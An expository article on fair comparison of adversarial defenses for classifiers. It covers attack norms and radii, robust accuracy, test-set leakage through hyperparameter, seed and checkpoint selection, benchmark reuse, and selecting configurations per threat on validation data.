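# Comparing adversarial defenses fairly: hyperparameter selection on validation data, average ranks and confidence intervals

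## What is being compared when adversarial defenses are compared?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine learning model misclassify it. Image classifiers that do well on ordinary photographs fail on such inputs even when no person would notice the change. An adversarial defense is a way of training or running a model that is meant to keep it accurate on adversarial examples. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) is the paper behind a public leaderboard of robust models. The paper put the literature at more than 3,000 papers and noted that it is often unclear which defenses help and which only defeat the attacks people usually try.

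A figure like "50% accurate under attack" means little unless the reader knows the data, the attack, how much the attacker could change, and how the defense was set up.

### Attack, norm and radius

Vos and Verwer (2022), in *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, illustrate the problem with a one-split decision tree and three samples. In a numerical version of their example, the tree uses a single feature, scaled from 0 to 1, and predicts class 0 below 0.5 and class 1 above. Sample A, at 0.2, belongs to class 0, while B, at 0.55, and C, at 0.9, belong to class 1. The tree classifies all three correctly. If an attacker can move each sample by at most 0.1, A and C stay on their own side of the split, but the attacker can turn B into an adversarial example by moving it to 0.45, where the tree predicts class 0.

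The limit of 0.1 is the radius, written ε, and the attack is the procedure that searches for a harmful change within that radius. At a radius of 0.04, this tree has no adversarial examples. At 0.35, A also has one, because it can reach 0.55, and only C has none.

When an input has one feature, the size of a change is the distance between the old and new values. An image has thousands of values, and the attacker can change all of them at once, so a norm is used to combine these changes into a single number. Suppose the attacker changes one pixel by 0.3 and another by 0.4. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, 0.4. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, 0.5, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum, 0.7.

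For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes, the RobustBench leaderboard uses ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm (eight of the 255 steps of pixel brightness) and ε = 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm. For the larger photographs of ImageNet, it uses 4/255 in ℓ∞. The two CIFAR-10 limits allow different changes. Adding 8/255 to all 3,072 values of an image stays within the ℓ∞ limit, but the change has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. Changing a single value by 0.5 stays within the ℓ2 limit but is about sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit. A model can therefore resist attacks bounded in one norm and fail against attacks bounded in another, which is why *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) tests ballot-reading classifiers against six kinds of norm-bounded attack instead of ℓ∞ alone.

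None of these norms captures what people find similar. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the choice of norm and radius as a modeling assumption. It also distinguishes this attacker, who alters inputs after training, from one who tampers with the training data. A defense against one may not protect against the other.

For the tree, anyone can find the worst change by looking, but most attacks on neural networks follow the gradient, which measures how the model's loss (its training penalty for wrong answers) responds to each input value. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, which moves every value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. On a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, with pixel values between 0 and 1, the attack raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% at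 an ℓ∞ radius of 0.25, a change that leaves the digits readable to people. The effect is large because the small changes add up across inputs. If the model has *n* inputs and weights of average size *m*, the attack shifts its score by ε*mn*, which grows with the number of inputs while the ℓ∞ size of the change stays at ε.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and pulls the result back inside the allowed region after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard tool. In the ℓ∞ case each step is

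$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right),$$

where *L* is the loss, θ stands for the model's weights, α is the step size, and Π is the projection back into the ball of radius ε around the original input. One attack together with one radius, in a stated norm, makes up a threat.

### Robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of examples (*x*, *y*), input and correct label, for which every allowed change leaves the prediction at *y*. For a classifier *f* and *n* examples,

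$$\mathrm{RA}_{\varepsilon}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\, f(x_i+\delta) = y_i \ \text{ for all } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon \,\right].$$

The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and *p* specifies the norm. The tree above has a robust accuracy of 3/3 at radius 0.04, 2/3 at 0.1 and 1/3 at 0.35. The 3-versus-7 classifier's accuracy falls from 98.4% on unaltered digits to 1% at radius 0.25. That 1% is its true robust accuracy, because the fast gradient sign method finds the most damaging change to the input of a linear model with two classes.

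Exact computation is impractical for deep networks. The words "for all" cover infinitely many changes, and Croce and colleagues note that the exact computation is NP-hard (in practice, infeasible at scale) even for networks with a single layer. Researchers therefore run an attack and count the examples that the network still classifies correctly. If the attack misses some adversarial examples, this figure is above the true value. Suppose an attacker of the tree only tries raising the feature. B moves to 0.65, the prediction stays correct, and the attacker reports 3/3 when the true value is 2/3. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) explain in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that any figure from an attack is an upper bound, since someone may discover a stronger attack.

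A weaker attack can substantially overstate a defense's robust accuracy. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained more than twenty defenses under identical conditions. One of them, FGSM-PGI, scored 56.4% on CIFAR-10 against ten steps of PGD but 49.9% against AutoAttack, a sequence of four different attacks. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) reports that AutoAttack gave a lower figure than the original publication for all but one of 49 published defenses. Mathematical certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy, but the bound is often so loose that it is little help in judging which of two defenses is better.

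### What a defense leaves open

Adversarial training is the best-known defense. At each step the training program attacks the current model and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered inputs. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the trainer solves the outer minimization. Using an early version of adversarial training, Goodfellow and colleagues cut a digit classifier's error on fast-gradient adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%.

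Anyone using such a method must first choose its hyperparameters, the settings that training does not learn. One is the training radius, the largest change the method is trained against. It can differ from the radius of the threat the model later faces. In *Robust Upper Bounds for Adversarial Training*, Bertsimas, Boix and colleagues (2021) tried eleven training radii, from 0.00001 to 10, for the methods they trained in the ℓ∞ norm.

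Another is a regularization weight. The defense TRADES, which *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) introduced, minimizes a loss with two terms, one for accuracy on unaltered data and one that pushes the decision boundary away from the data. The weight sets how much accuracy on unaltered data to give up for a more distant boundary.

A defense's measured robustness also depends on when training stops. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, followed one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model through training. Its error under PGD fell to a low of 43.2% midway and rose back to 51.4% by the end.

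A configuration is one setting of all the hyperparameters. Bertsimas and colleagues tried eleven training radii and seven learning rates, which make 77 configurations of one defense on one dataset, and so up to 77 different models. The name of a defense therefore refers to many models, and a comparison needs a rule for choosing which one represents it.

### Training, validation and test data

The simplest benchmark splits the data into a training set and a test set. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, states that "Anything goes on the training set", and researchers use the test set to rank the models. Choosing among 77 configurations requires a third set, for validation. Researchers fit each model's weights on the training data, choose between configurations on validation data that were not used to fit the weights,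 and take the final measurement on the test data after making all the choices.

The proportions vary widely. Bertsimas and colleagues split each tabular dataset into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. Pan and Yao held back 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images before training, and kept the saved version of each model that was most accurate on those images under a ten-step PGD attack. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, worked with networks of linked items, such as citation graphs, and used 10% for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing. They averaged the test results over five random splits. Unlike Pan and Yao, they did not attack the validation data.

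### The table of results

The results of a comparison fit in a table with one column per defense and one row per combination of dataset and threat. Each combination is called a cell, so a cell here is a whole row rather than a single box. Each entry in the table is the robust accuracy of one defense in one cell.

The entries below come from experiments by Bertsimas and colleagues on Fashion MNIST, a set of small grayscale pictures of clothing. They ran PGD and a one-step gradient attack and recorded the lower of the two accuracies. The columns show ordinary training, adversarial training with PGD, and their own two methods, RUB and aRUB. RUB trains on a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss for ℓ1 changes. aRUB trains on an approximation of such a bound that takes less compute, here for ℓ∞ changes.

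| Cell (dataset, norm of attack, radius) | Ordinary training | Adversarial training (PGD) | aRUB | RUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.01 | 85.27 | 87.77 | 86.68 | 86.45 |
| Fashion MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.1 | 58.32 | 80.43 | 79.80 | 65.08 |
| Fashion MNIST, ℓ2, 2.8 | 46.60 | 68.20 | 65.43 | 60.51 |
| Fashion MNIST, ℓ1, 2.8 | 85.00 | 87.11 | 87.03 | 87.93 |
| Fashion MNIST, ℓ1, 28 | 68.98 | 73.16 | 71.25 | 75.70 |

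Adversarial training comes first in the top three rows. RUB comes third in those rows but first in both ℓ1 rows, which use the type of attack it was designed to resist. The margins also vary, with RUB trailing adversarial training by 1.3 points at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.01 and by more than 15 at 0.1. Publishing only one of these five rows could therefore make either method look better, depending on the row chosen.

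One way to address this is to test several radii per dataset. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), which also finds rankings at a single radius brittle, instead proposes scoring each defense on its whole curve of robustness against perturbation size. The score measures how close the curve comes to the best that any defense in the pool achieves on each example. The row label then no longer needs a radius, but it still includes the dataset.

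### Why one dataset is too little

All five rows above come from the same set of clothing images. More images of the same kind would make each entry more precise, but imprecision is rarely the main problem. With 10,000 test images and a robust accuracy near 50%, the standard error from sampling images is about half a percentage point. That error only reflects variation among images from the same source, so it can't be used to judge how the defense would do on X-rays or sensor readings.

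Differences between datasets can be far larger than that. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) compared their fast form of adversarial training with a rival method, AAER, which they ran at settings from earlier work. The two methods looked nearly equal on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, where they scored 18.6% and 17.2% against AutoAttack. On PathMNIST, a set of medical tissue images, they scored 35.5% and 1.9%.

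A claim about CIFAR-10 can legitimately rest on CIFAR-10 alone, but a claim that one method beats another in general needs more datasets. For the general claim, each dataset counts as a single observation, however many images it holds, and one observation gives no estimate of the spread. However, every added dataset means training every configuration again. Pan and Yao used three image datasets, and Ngo and colleagues used six graphs. Larger collections exist where models are small, such as the archive of 128 time-series datasets that *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* (2025) draws on.

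### The procedure in five steps

Bertsimas and colleagues supply the closest precedent for a full comparison. On 46 datasets from the UCI collection, a public repository, they selected hyperparameters on validation data for each dataset, attack and radius. They then ranked the defenses on every dataset and plotted average ranks with 95% confidence intervals. Written out as steps, with resampling of datasets as the source of the interval, the procedure is:

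1. Fix the datasets and the threats.
2. In each cell, select one configuration of every defense by its robust accuracy on the validation data.
3. Measure each selected configuration once on the test data.
4. Rank the defenses within each cell, with 1 for the best, and average each defense's ranks over the datasets.
5. Attach to every average rank an interval that comes from resampling whole datasets with replacement.

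## How does the test set leak into a robustness result, and how much does it matter?

The procedure allows one test measurement for each selected configuration. This guards against test leakage, which is any influence of test data on a choice made before the final measurement. Leakage can happen even if nobody trains on the test examples. Reporting the highest of several test scores is enough, because the scores are noisy and the highest is usually high partly by luck.

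Machine learning researchers justify a new method largely by showing that it beats the best existing score, as *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes. This tempts them to tune on the test set.

### Routes of leakage

The test set leaks most directly through the choice of configuration. Someone who trains 77 configurations of a defense, attacks all of them on the test data and publishes the best result has used the test set for selection. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, found this practice in well-known projects that measure ordinary accuracy. Sometimes the reason is that researchers don't have the test labels. The organizers of GLUE, a collection of language tasks, withhold the official test labels, so researchers use the development data both to tune their models and to report results.

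The test set can also leak into a result through the choice of random seed. The seed sets a network's starting weights and often the order of the training data, so changing it produces a different model even when all other settings stay the same. On the smaller GLUE tasks, the developers of the language model BERT restarted training several times and kept the run that scored highest on the development data. Fregonara and colleagues also recount a 2021 experiment in which David Picard tried up to 10,000 seeds on image datasets. Accuracy varied little on average, but Picard easily found seeds that did much better or worse than the rest.

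Test scores can also influence which variant of a defense authors report. The leaderboard RobustBench lists four models from one 2020 paper, with robust accuracies from 56.82% to 65.87% on CIFAR-10. They differ in network size and in whether their training used extra data. Showing all four is harmless, but picking one by its test score and calling it "the defense" would have made that score slightly too high. Using test examples to choose the radius or tune the attack leaks information too.

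Finally, test data can leak across a field even if each author is careful. Researchers see which defenses did well on a public test set and reuse their components in new ones, so results on the same test examples influence later designs.

### The stopping epoch

Researchers can hardly avoid choosing when to stop adversarial training, because a network's test error under attack can start rising partway through. Deep networks trained on unaltered data usually keep improving on test data for as long as training continues, so researchers tend to let them run. In the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model that Rice and colleagues followed, test error under attack began to climb soon after the first cut in the learning rate, while the loss on the attacked training data kept falling. They called this robust overfitting.

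Error under attack also rose after reaching its lowest point on datasets other than CIFAR-10. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it rose from 39.0% to 45.6% by the end of training, and on ImageNet it rose from 62.7% to 85.5%. Smoother learning-rate schedules did not prevent this. The researchers also tried regularization and data augmentation, but only extra unlabeled data, combined with early stopping, did clearly better than early stopping alone.

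Much of TRADES's apparent advantage over standard adversarial training came from stopping training at a better moment. Its published robust error on CIFAR-10 was 43.4%, which looked like a clear improvement. Rice and colleagues traced that figure to the checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) with the best robust accuracy on the test set. When they reran TRADES, its error was 44.1% at the best checkpoint and 50.6% at the end of training. Standard adversarial training had an error of 42.3% when they used the same network, attack and method of choosing a checkpoint.

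Choosing the checkpoint by test error "leaks test set information", as the authors put it, so they also tried choosing it without the test set. They held back 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images, as Pan and Yao did later, and kept the checkpoint that did best on them under attack. With a smaller network than in the TRADES comparison, this gave a test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the best checkpoint by test error.

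The leak added about 0.2 points, while early stopping added several. The two effects are easy to confuse. If one defense stops early and its rival trains to the end, the comparison is unfair, but most of the gap reflects a real difference between the saved models. Choosing the stopping point on a validation set would have produced nearly all of that gap.

### How much luck adds

A simple model gives the size of the leak. Suppose a defense has *m* configurations that are equally good, each with true robust accuracy *p*, and a researcher attacks all of them on *n* test examples. Each example counts as right or wrong, so a measured accuracy misses *p* by a random error with standard deviation

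$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Unless *n* is very small, the error is close to normal, and the measured accuracy of configuration *j* is *p* + σ*Z*ⱼ, where *Z*ⱼ is a standard normal variable. The researcher reports the largest of the *m* figures. Its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_j\,(p+\sigma Z_j)\right] = p + \sigma e_m, \qquad e_m = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(Z_1,\dots,Z_m)\right].$$

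If the errors are independent, then

$$e_m = m\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{m-1}\,dz,$$

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative distribution function. For a single configuration *e*₁ is zero, so one measurement is right on average. For five configurations the value is 1.16, and for thirty it is 2.04.

If the true robust accuracy is 50% and the test set has 200 examples, as it would after a 60/20/20 split of a 1,000-example tabular dataset, σ is 3.5 points. The best of five configurations then looks 4.1 points better than it is, and the best of thirty looks 7.2 points better.

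| Equally good configurations | *e*ₘ | Gain with 200 test examples | Same, errors correlated at 0.8 | Gain with 10,000 test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 4.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 7.2 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 77 | 2.41 | 8.5 | 3.8 | 1.2 |

All gains are in percentage points, and the last column assumes independent errors. A defense with thirty settings appears about 3 points better than an equally good defense with five. With 10,000 test examples (last column), this advantage falls to less than half a point.

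Independence is a pessimistic assumption. Two configurations of one defense face the same test examples and tend to fail on the same hard ones. To include this, split each error into a part *C* that all configurations share and a part *U*ⱼ that is particular to one of them:

$$Z_j = \sqrt{\rho}\,C + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,U_j.$$

Here ρ is the correlation between any two errors. The shared part of the errors moves every score up or down together, so it doesn't affect which configuration scores highest, and the expected gain from choosing the maximum falls to σ√(1−ρ) *e*ₘ. At a correlation of 0.8, √(1−ρ) is 0.45, which cuts the gains by more than half. For two configurations with 50% robust accuracy, that correlation means exactly one of them is right on 10% of the examples, compared with 50% if their errors were independent. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) is named after this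 effect.

Correlation between the errors helps less once the results are converted to ranks. Suppose two defenses are equally good, one with 30 configurations and one with five, and all 35 errors are equally correlated. The shared part of the error cancels out when the defenses are compared, so each configuration is equally likely to have the top score. Ignoring ties, the defense with 30 configurations wins with probability 30/35, or 86%. Over many datasets its average rank would be about 1.14, against 1.86 for the other. A gain of 1.4 points is enough to produce this difference when the defenses are equally good, but it matters much less if the defense with five configurations is truly better by several points.

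The model also assumes that all configurations are equally good. Usually some are plainly bad and only a few are close to the best, which makes the effective *m* smaller. If one configuration is clearly the best, selecting on validation data and selecting on test data both pick it, and the leak is zero.

### A direct measurement

Fregonara and colleagues measured the inflation by deliberately tuning on test data. They used five benchmarks: MNIST-1D (a small artificial version of the handwritten-digit task), CIFAR-10, and the GLUE tasks RTE (entailment), MRPC (paraphrase) and CoLA (grammar). On each benchmark they compared eight network architectures. They made 30 runs per architecture and trained 30 randomly drawn configurations in each run, for a total of 7,200 models per benchmark and 36,000 in all.

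For each run, the researchers drew a new training set with replacement and divided the remaining examples equally between validation and test. After training the 30 models, they selected one by validation accuracy and one by test accuracy, and compared the two on the test data. Both selections came from the same 30 models, so the difference is due to the selection rule alone.

The table sets their results beside the formula above, applied with thirty configurations, independent errors and the average accuracy on each benchmark.

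| Benchmark | Test examples per run | Gain by the formula | Measured gain, mean of 8 models | Models that overtook a rival, only one side tuned on test data | Same, all tuned on test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 3.7 | 1.1 | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| RTE | 509 | 4.2 | 1.8 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| MRPC | 750 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 5 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
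| CoLA | 1,763 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

The measured gains are between a quarter and a half of what the formula gives, about as expected with correlated errors and unequal configurations. For single architectures, the gains ranged from 0.08 points on CIFAR-10 to 2.81 on RTE. In 48% of the CIFAR-10 runs the gain was exactly zero, nearly always because both rules led to the same model.

A further check on CIFAR-10.1, a separate set of 2,000 images similar to those in CIFAR-10, confirmed that the gain on CIFAR-10 was luck. The models selected on validation data averaged 86.16% on the new set, and the models selected on test data averaged 86.12%.

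The last two columns of the table matter most for comparisons. When the researchers tuned one model on test data and its rivals on validation data, that model overtook a rival in 18 of 40 cases. When they tuned every model on test data, this happened in only 2 of 40 cases, and both times the two models were nearly tied to begin with. The top model never changed. Tuning on test data had raised all the scores by similar amounts.

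In 35 of 40 cases, Fregonara and colleagues found that the average gain from tuning on the test set was smaller than the standard deviation of the validation-tuned accuracy across the 30 runs. A gain this small can still matter. Averaging over more runs or datasets shrinks the variation between runs, which goes in both directions, but doesn't remove the gain from test tuning, which is never negative. For the smallest CIFAR-10 network, the gain was 0.18 points and the standard deviation was 0.25. The standard error of a 30-run average is then about 0.05, so the gain is nearly four times the standard error.

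The paper does not recommend tuning on test data. It argues that published results obtained this way still have some value when compared with each other, and it asks researchers to disclose when they have done it. It also warns that random search is a mild test, because each configuration in the experiment was chosen independently of earlier results. A person or program that adjusts the next trial after seeing the last test score could exploit the test set further.

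The study's design limits what we can conclude about defenses in two ways. First, every architecture had the same budget of thirty configurations, so the study did not cover the case worked out above, where one method has thirty settings and its rival has five. Second, the researchers measured ordinary accuracy rather than robust accuracy. Many robust results are near 50% accuracy, where random error is largest. With this experiment's CIFAR-10 test sets, σ would be about 0.5 points at 50% accuracy, compared with 0.2 at the 94% these networks reached.

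### Can a shared bias favor one side?

Tuning on the test set can change the ranking of defenses if it raises some scores more than others. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, give evidence that the increase can differ between methods. They compared three similar classifiers (kernel ridge regression, kernel logistic regression and a Gaussian process classifier) on thirteen small datasets, most with 100 random splits into training and test data.

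In the sound version of the experiment, they selected hyperparameters separately for each split, using only its training data. The three ranked about equally, with average ranks of 1.92, 2.08 and 2.00. They then tried a shortcut used in many published studies, which selects hyperparameters on the first five splits and applies their median values to all the splits. Some examples used to set the hyperparameters then reappear as test examples.

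When only kernel ridge regression was tuned on test data, its average rank improved to 1.23 and the other two methods' ranks worsened to 2.38 each. Its advantage was significant under a standard test, though the method itself had not changed. Fregonara and colleagues also found that tuning only one side of a comparison on test data produces false winners.

The two studies disagree about what happens when every method uses the biased procedure. When Cawley and Talbot applied it to all three classifiers, kernel ridge regression had an average rank of 1.54 and the other two had 2.23 each. The difference was not statistically significant, but the procedure had helped kernel ridge regression more than the others. The benefit was significantly larger for kernel ridge regression than for the Gaussian process classifier on five of the thirteen datasets. On a heart-disease dataset, the procedure lowered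 the error of kernel ridge regression by 1.0 points and that of the Gaussian process classifier by 0.3. They concluded that biased procedures favor whichever method is most prone to overfitting during selection.

Reused test examples only partly explain the lower errors. Cawley and Talbot repeated the experiment on artificial data with no overlap between the samples, and the shortcut still gave lower errors, because a median of five choices varies less than a single choice. The ranks above therefore reflect both leakage and the real benefit of using a median.

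Another of their experiments is closer to the leakage in robustness papers. They tuned kernel ridge regression once on all the data, then split the data and measured the error with those settings fixed. This made the error look lower than tuning inside each split did, on all thirteen datasets and by up to 1.2 points, even though there were only two hyperparameters to tune. In many cases this bias was as large as the typical difference between competing classifiers.

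Adversarial defenses probably resemble the classifiers in Cawley and Talbot more than the architectures in Fregonara and colleagues. One defense may have a training radius, a regularization weight and a stopping epoch to choose, while another has only a learning rate. A defense can gain more from tuning on the test set if it has more such choices and its measured robustness varies more between them. Tuning everything on the test set is therefore a reasonable approximation for methods with similar budgets and large test sets, but a poor one for small datasets and for defenses with unequal budgets.

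### Years of reuse of one public test set

The strictest rule would be to use each test set only once. Moritz Hardt, who wrote a 2026 book on benchmarks, says in an article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that the rule in statistics was to lock test sets in a vault, but machine learning researchers put them on the internet. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10.

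In April 2026 the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10, at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, listed 98 defenses published from 2018 to 2024. Croce and colleagues run AutoAttack on each submission independently of its authors. This guards against misreported figures but not against selection, because the test images are public and authors can try as many configurations on them as they like before submitting one. The organizers also worried that defenses would adapt to AutoAttack, so they invite evaluations with other attacks. If those attacks use the same images, they remove only part of the advantage a configuration gained by chance on those images.

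The leaderboard rises from 44.04% for the model of Mądry and colleagues to 73.71% for the top entry. With 10,000 test images, even the best of 10,000 equally good models would gain only about 2 points from luck on average, if their errors were independent and nobody used earlier scores to design later models. Almost all of the rise must therefore have another source. However, modest selection on the test set could reorder the nine defenses in places 44 to 52, which score between 57.58% and 56.82%.

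Studies of ordinary accuracy have mostly found that reusing a test set does little harm. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) tested classifiers on new images, collected by following the original procedure as closely as possible. All the classifiers did worse on the new images, but the paper found no sign of overfitting to the old test set, and the best models had an even larger lead. It attributed the drop to a small difference between the two sets of images. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) found little evidence of severe overfitting in more than a hundred competitions on the platform Kaggle, where entrants see a public ranking for months and a separate test set, used once, decides the winners.

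In the Max Planck Institute article, Hardt argues that benchmarks have worked despite breaking the rules, because the order of models carries over from one dataset to another even where the accuracies do not. Hardt is therefore less strict than the image of the vault suggests, although Fregonara and colleagues cite the book for the extreme view that tuning on test data counts as academic fraud. Hardt's argument is encouraging for a method based on ranks.

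Avrim Blum and Hardt offer one explanation for the good record. A leaderboard that reports a score only when it clearly beats the previous best reveals little about its test set, because most submissions yield no new information. Researchers who react only to convincing improvements over the best earlier result are in much the same position. The number of test examples needed then grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, so going from 100 submissions to 10,000 requires about twice as many examples.

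*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that this protection can weaken when a benchmark measures several things at once. Suppose three models are submitted in order, with losses on two tasks of (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1). The second model beats the first if the tasks are weighted equally, and the third beats both if only the second task counts. Each submission sets a new record under some weighting, so each one reveals something about the test set. In the worst case, the required test set grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so going from 100 to 10,000 submissions takes about ten times as many examples. The paper proves that the number of criteria needed for this worst case grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions.

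They also attacked four real benchmarks for language models. Their program submitted thousands of random rules for sending each question to one of two models, then used the feedback to combine those rules into a final entry. It received a result only when an entry set a new record. When a record meant a better overall score, the final entry ranked first on the reused test data but not on fresh data in 49% of trials. This rose to 95% when the program received task-by-task results for every entry that no earlier entry had matched or beaten on all tasks.

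A robustness benchmark with several attacks and radii gives this richer kind of feedback, because a defense can lead at one radius and trail at another. The good record of single-score benchmarks may therefore not extend to it. However, the language-model experiments used a program built to exploit the feedback, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the same problem arises in ordinary development.

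## How are hyperparameters selected on validation data for each attack and radius?

Choosing on validation data keeps test scores out of the search, so a benchmark can cover many attacks and radii without giving researchers detailed feedback from the test set. They train every configuration of a defense, attack each resulting model on the validation examples under every threat, and keep the best configuration for each threat separately:

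```
fix the datasets, threats, defenses, configurations,
    selection score and tie rule

for each dataset:
    split it into train, validation and test
    for each defense:
        for each configuration c:
            model[c] = fit the defense on train, using c
            for each threat t:
                attack model[c] on validation under t
                score[c, t] = robust accuracy
        for each threat t:
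            best = the configuration with the highest score under t
            attack model[best] on test under t
            record its robust accuracy in the cell (dataset, t)
```

Suppose a defense has three configurations that differ only in training radius, and the threats are PGD at radii of 0.05 and 0.2. The validation attacks give these robust accuracies:

| Training radius | Threat: PGD at 0.05 | Threat: PGD at 0.2 |
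|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 72% | 35% |
| 0.1 | 70% | 48% |
| 0.2 | 61% | 52% |

The model trained at 0.05 represents the defense in the first cell, and the model trained at 0.2 represents it in the second. The researcher attacks each of these two models once on the test data and never uses that data to attack the third.

Many papers use a looser rule than per-threat selection. For example, *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) tuned the noise level of a rival defense by keeping, for each model, the value that did best against most of the attacks. Per-threat selection could have produced a different value for each attack.

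Researchers should settle everything in the first line of the pseudocode before they attack any model. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), for example, lists attack settings that were fixed before any evaluation. The validation attack must also be strong enough to expose weak configurations. Preprocessing that depends on the data, such as rescaling each feature by its average and spread, should be fitted only on the training data.

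### Ties, refitting and repeated seeds

With 100 validation examples, robust accuracy changes in steps of one percentage point, so ties are common. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, tuned a classifier of gene-expression data and broke ties in favor of the setting that used fewer genes. A similar rule for defenses is to prefer the configuration with higher clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered data) on the validation set and, if that is also tied, the one that comes first in a list written beforehand.

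After choosing a configuration, a researcher can retrain it on the training and validation data together. With a 60/20/20 split, this adds a third more training examples, which helps most on small datasets. However, no validation data is left to check the new model before the test, which is risky for methods whose training sometimes collapses. Adversarial training also needs validation data to decide when to stop, but the refit can reuse the number of epochs that worked best the first time. The researcher should retrain either all the defenses this way or none of them.

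Researchers should average results over seeds instead of selecting the best seed the way they select hyperparameters, because a seed that did well in one run gives no reason to expect good results on other data. Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness*, trained each of 50 configurations ten times on each dataset and averaged the results. Searching with one seed and then retraining only the selected configuration with several takes less compute. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* averages over seeds within each dataset first and then across datasets, so each dataset counts as one observation.

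### How validation noise limits the choice

Validation scores have the same kind of sampling error as test scores. A dataset of 500 examples, split 60/20/20, has 100 for validation. If a configuration's true robust accuracy is *p* = 0.6, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{100}} = 0.049,$$

or 4.9 points. Measured scores anywhere from about 50% to 70% would be unsurprising.

Comparing two configurations on the same examples is more precise, because only the examples on which they disagree affect the difference. Suppose configuration X has a true robust accuracy of 62% and Y has 60%. On 6% of examples only X is right, and on 4% only Y is right. The standard error of the difference is then

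$$\sqrt{\frac{0.06 + 0.04 - 0.02^2}{100}} = 0.032,$$

or 3.2 points, which is more than the true difference of 2. Y scores higher than X about 21% of the time, and the two tie about 10% of the time. With 1,000 validation examples, Y scores higher only about 2% of the time.

If Y is picked by mistake, the defense is reported with a configuration 2 points worse than its best. The test result is still unbiased, because the test examples were not used to choose the configuration. The loss tends to be largest when configurations differ by about as much as the noise, because a mistake matters little when they differ by less and is rare when they differ by much more.

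Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured how often noise causes a search to end on a worse configuration. They reanalyzed published searches that had recorded both validation and test results, comparing each search's final choice with the configurations that had led on validation data earlier in the search. In more than a third of the searches, tuning had barely improved on the starting point. Among the rest, the final choice did as well on test data as any earlier leader in about 60% of searches, and worse than the default or the first configuration tried in about 10%.

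In one of the reanalyzed experiments, which had varied the amount of data and the validation method, Schneider and colleagues found that using 5,000 examples instead of 500 cut the odds of such a mistake by almost half. Longer searches raised the odds, though the effect leveled off. None of these searches involved attacks, and noise may lead to the wrong choice more often for defenses, since their accuracies are often near 50%. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) notes that there is no agreed solution.

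### Small datasets

Cross-validation gets more validation examples out of the same data. In *k*-fold cross-validation, the researcher sets the test data aside and divides the rest into *k* folds of equal size, then trains *k* models for each configuration, each on all folds but one, and attacks each model on the fold left out of its training. The score is the robust accuracy over all the folds together.

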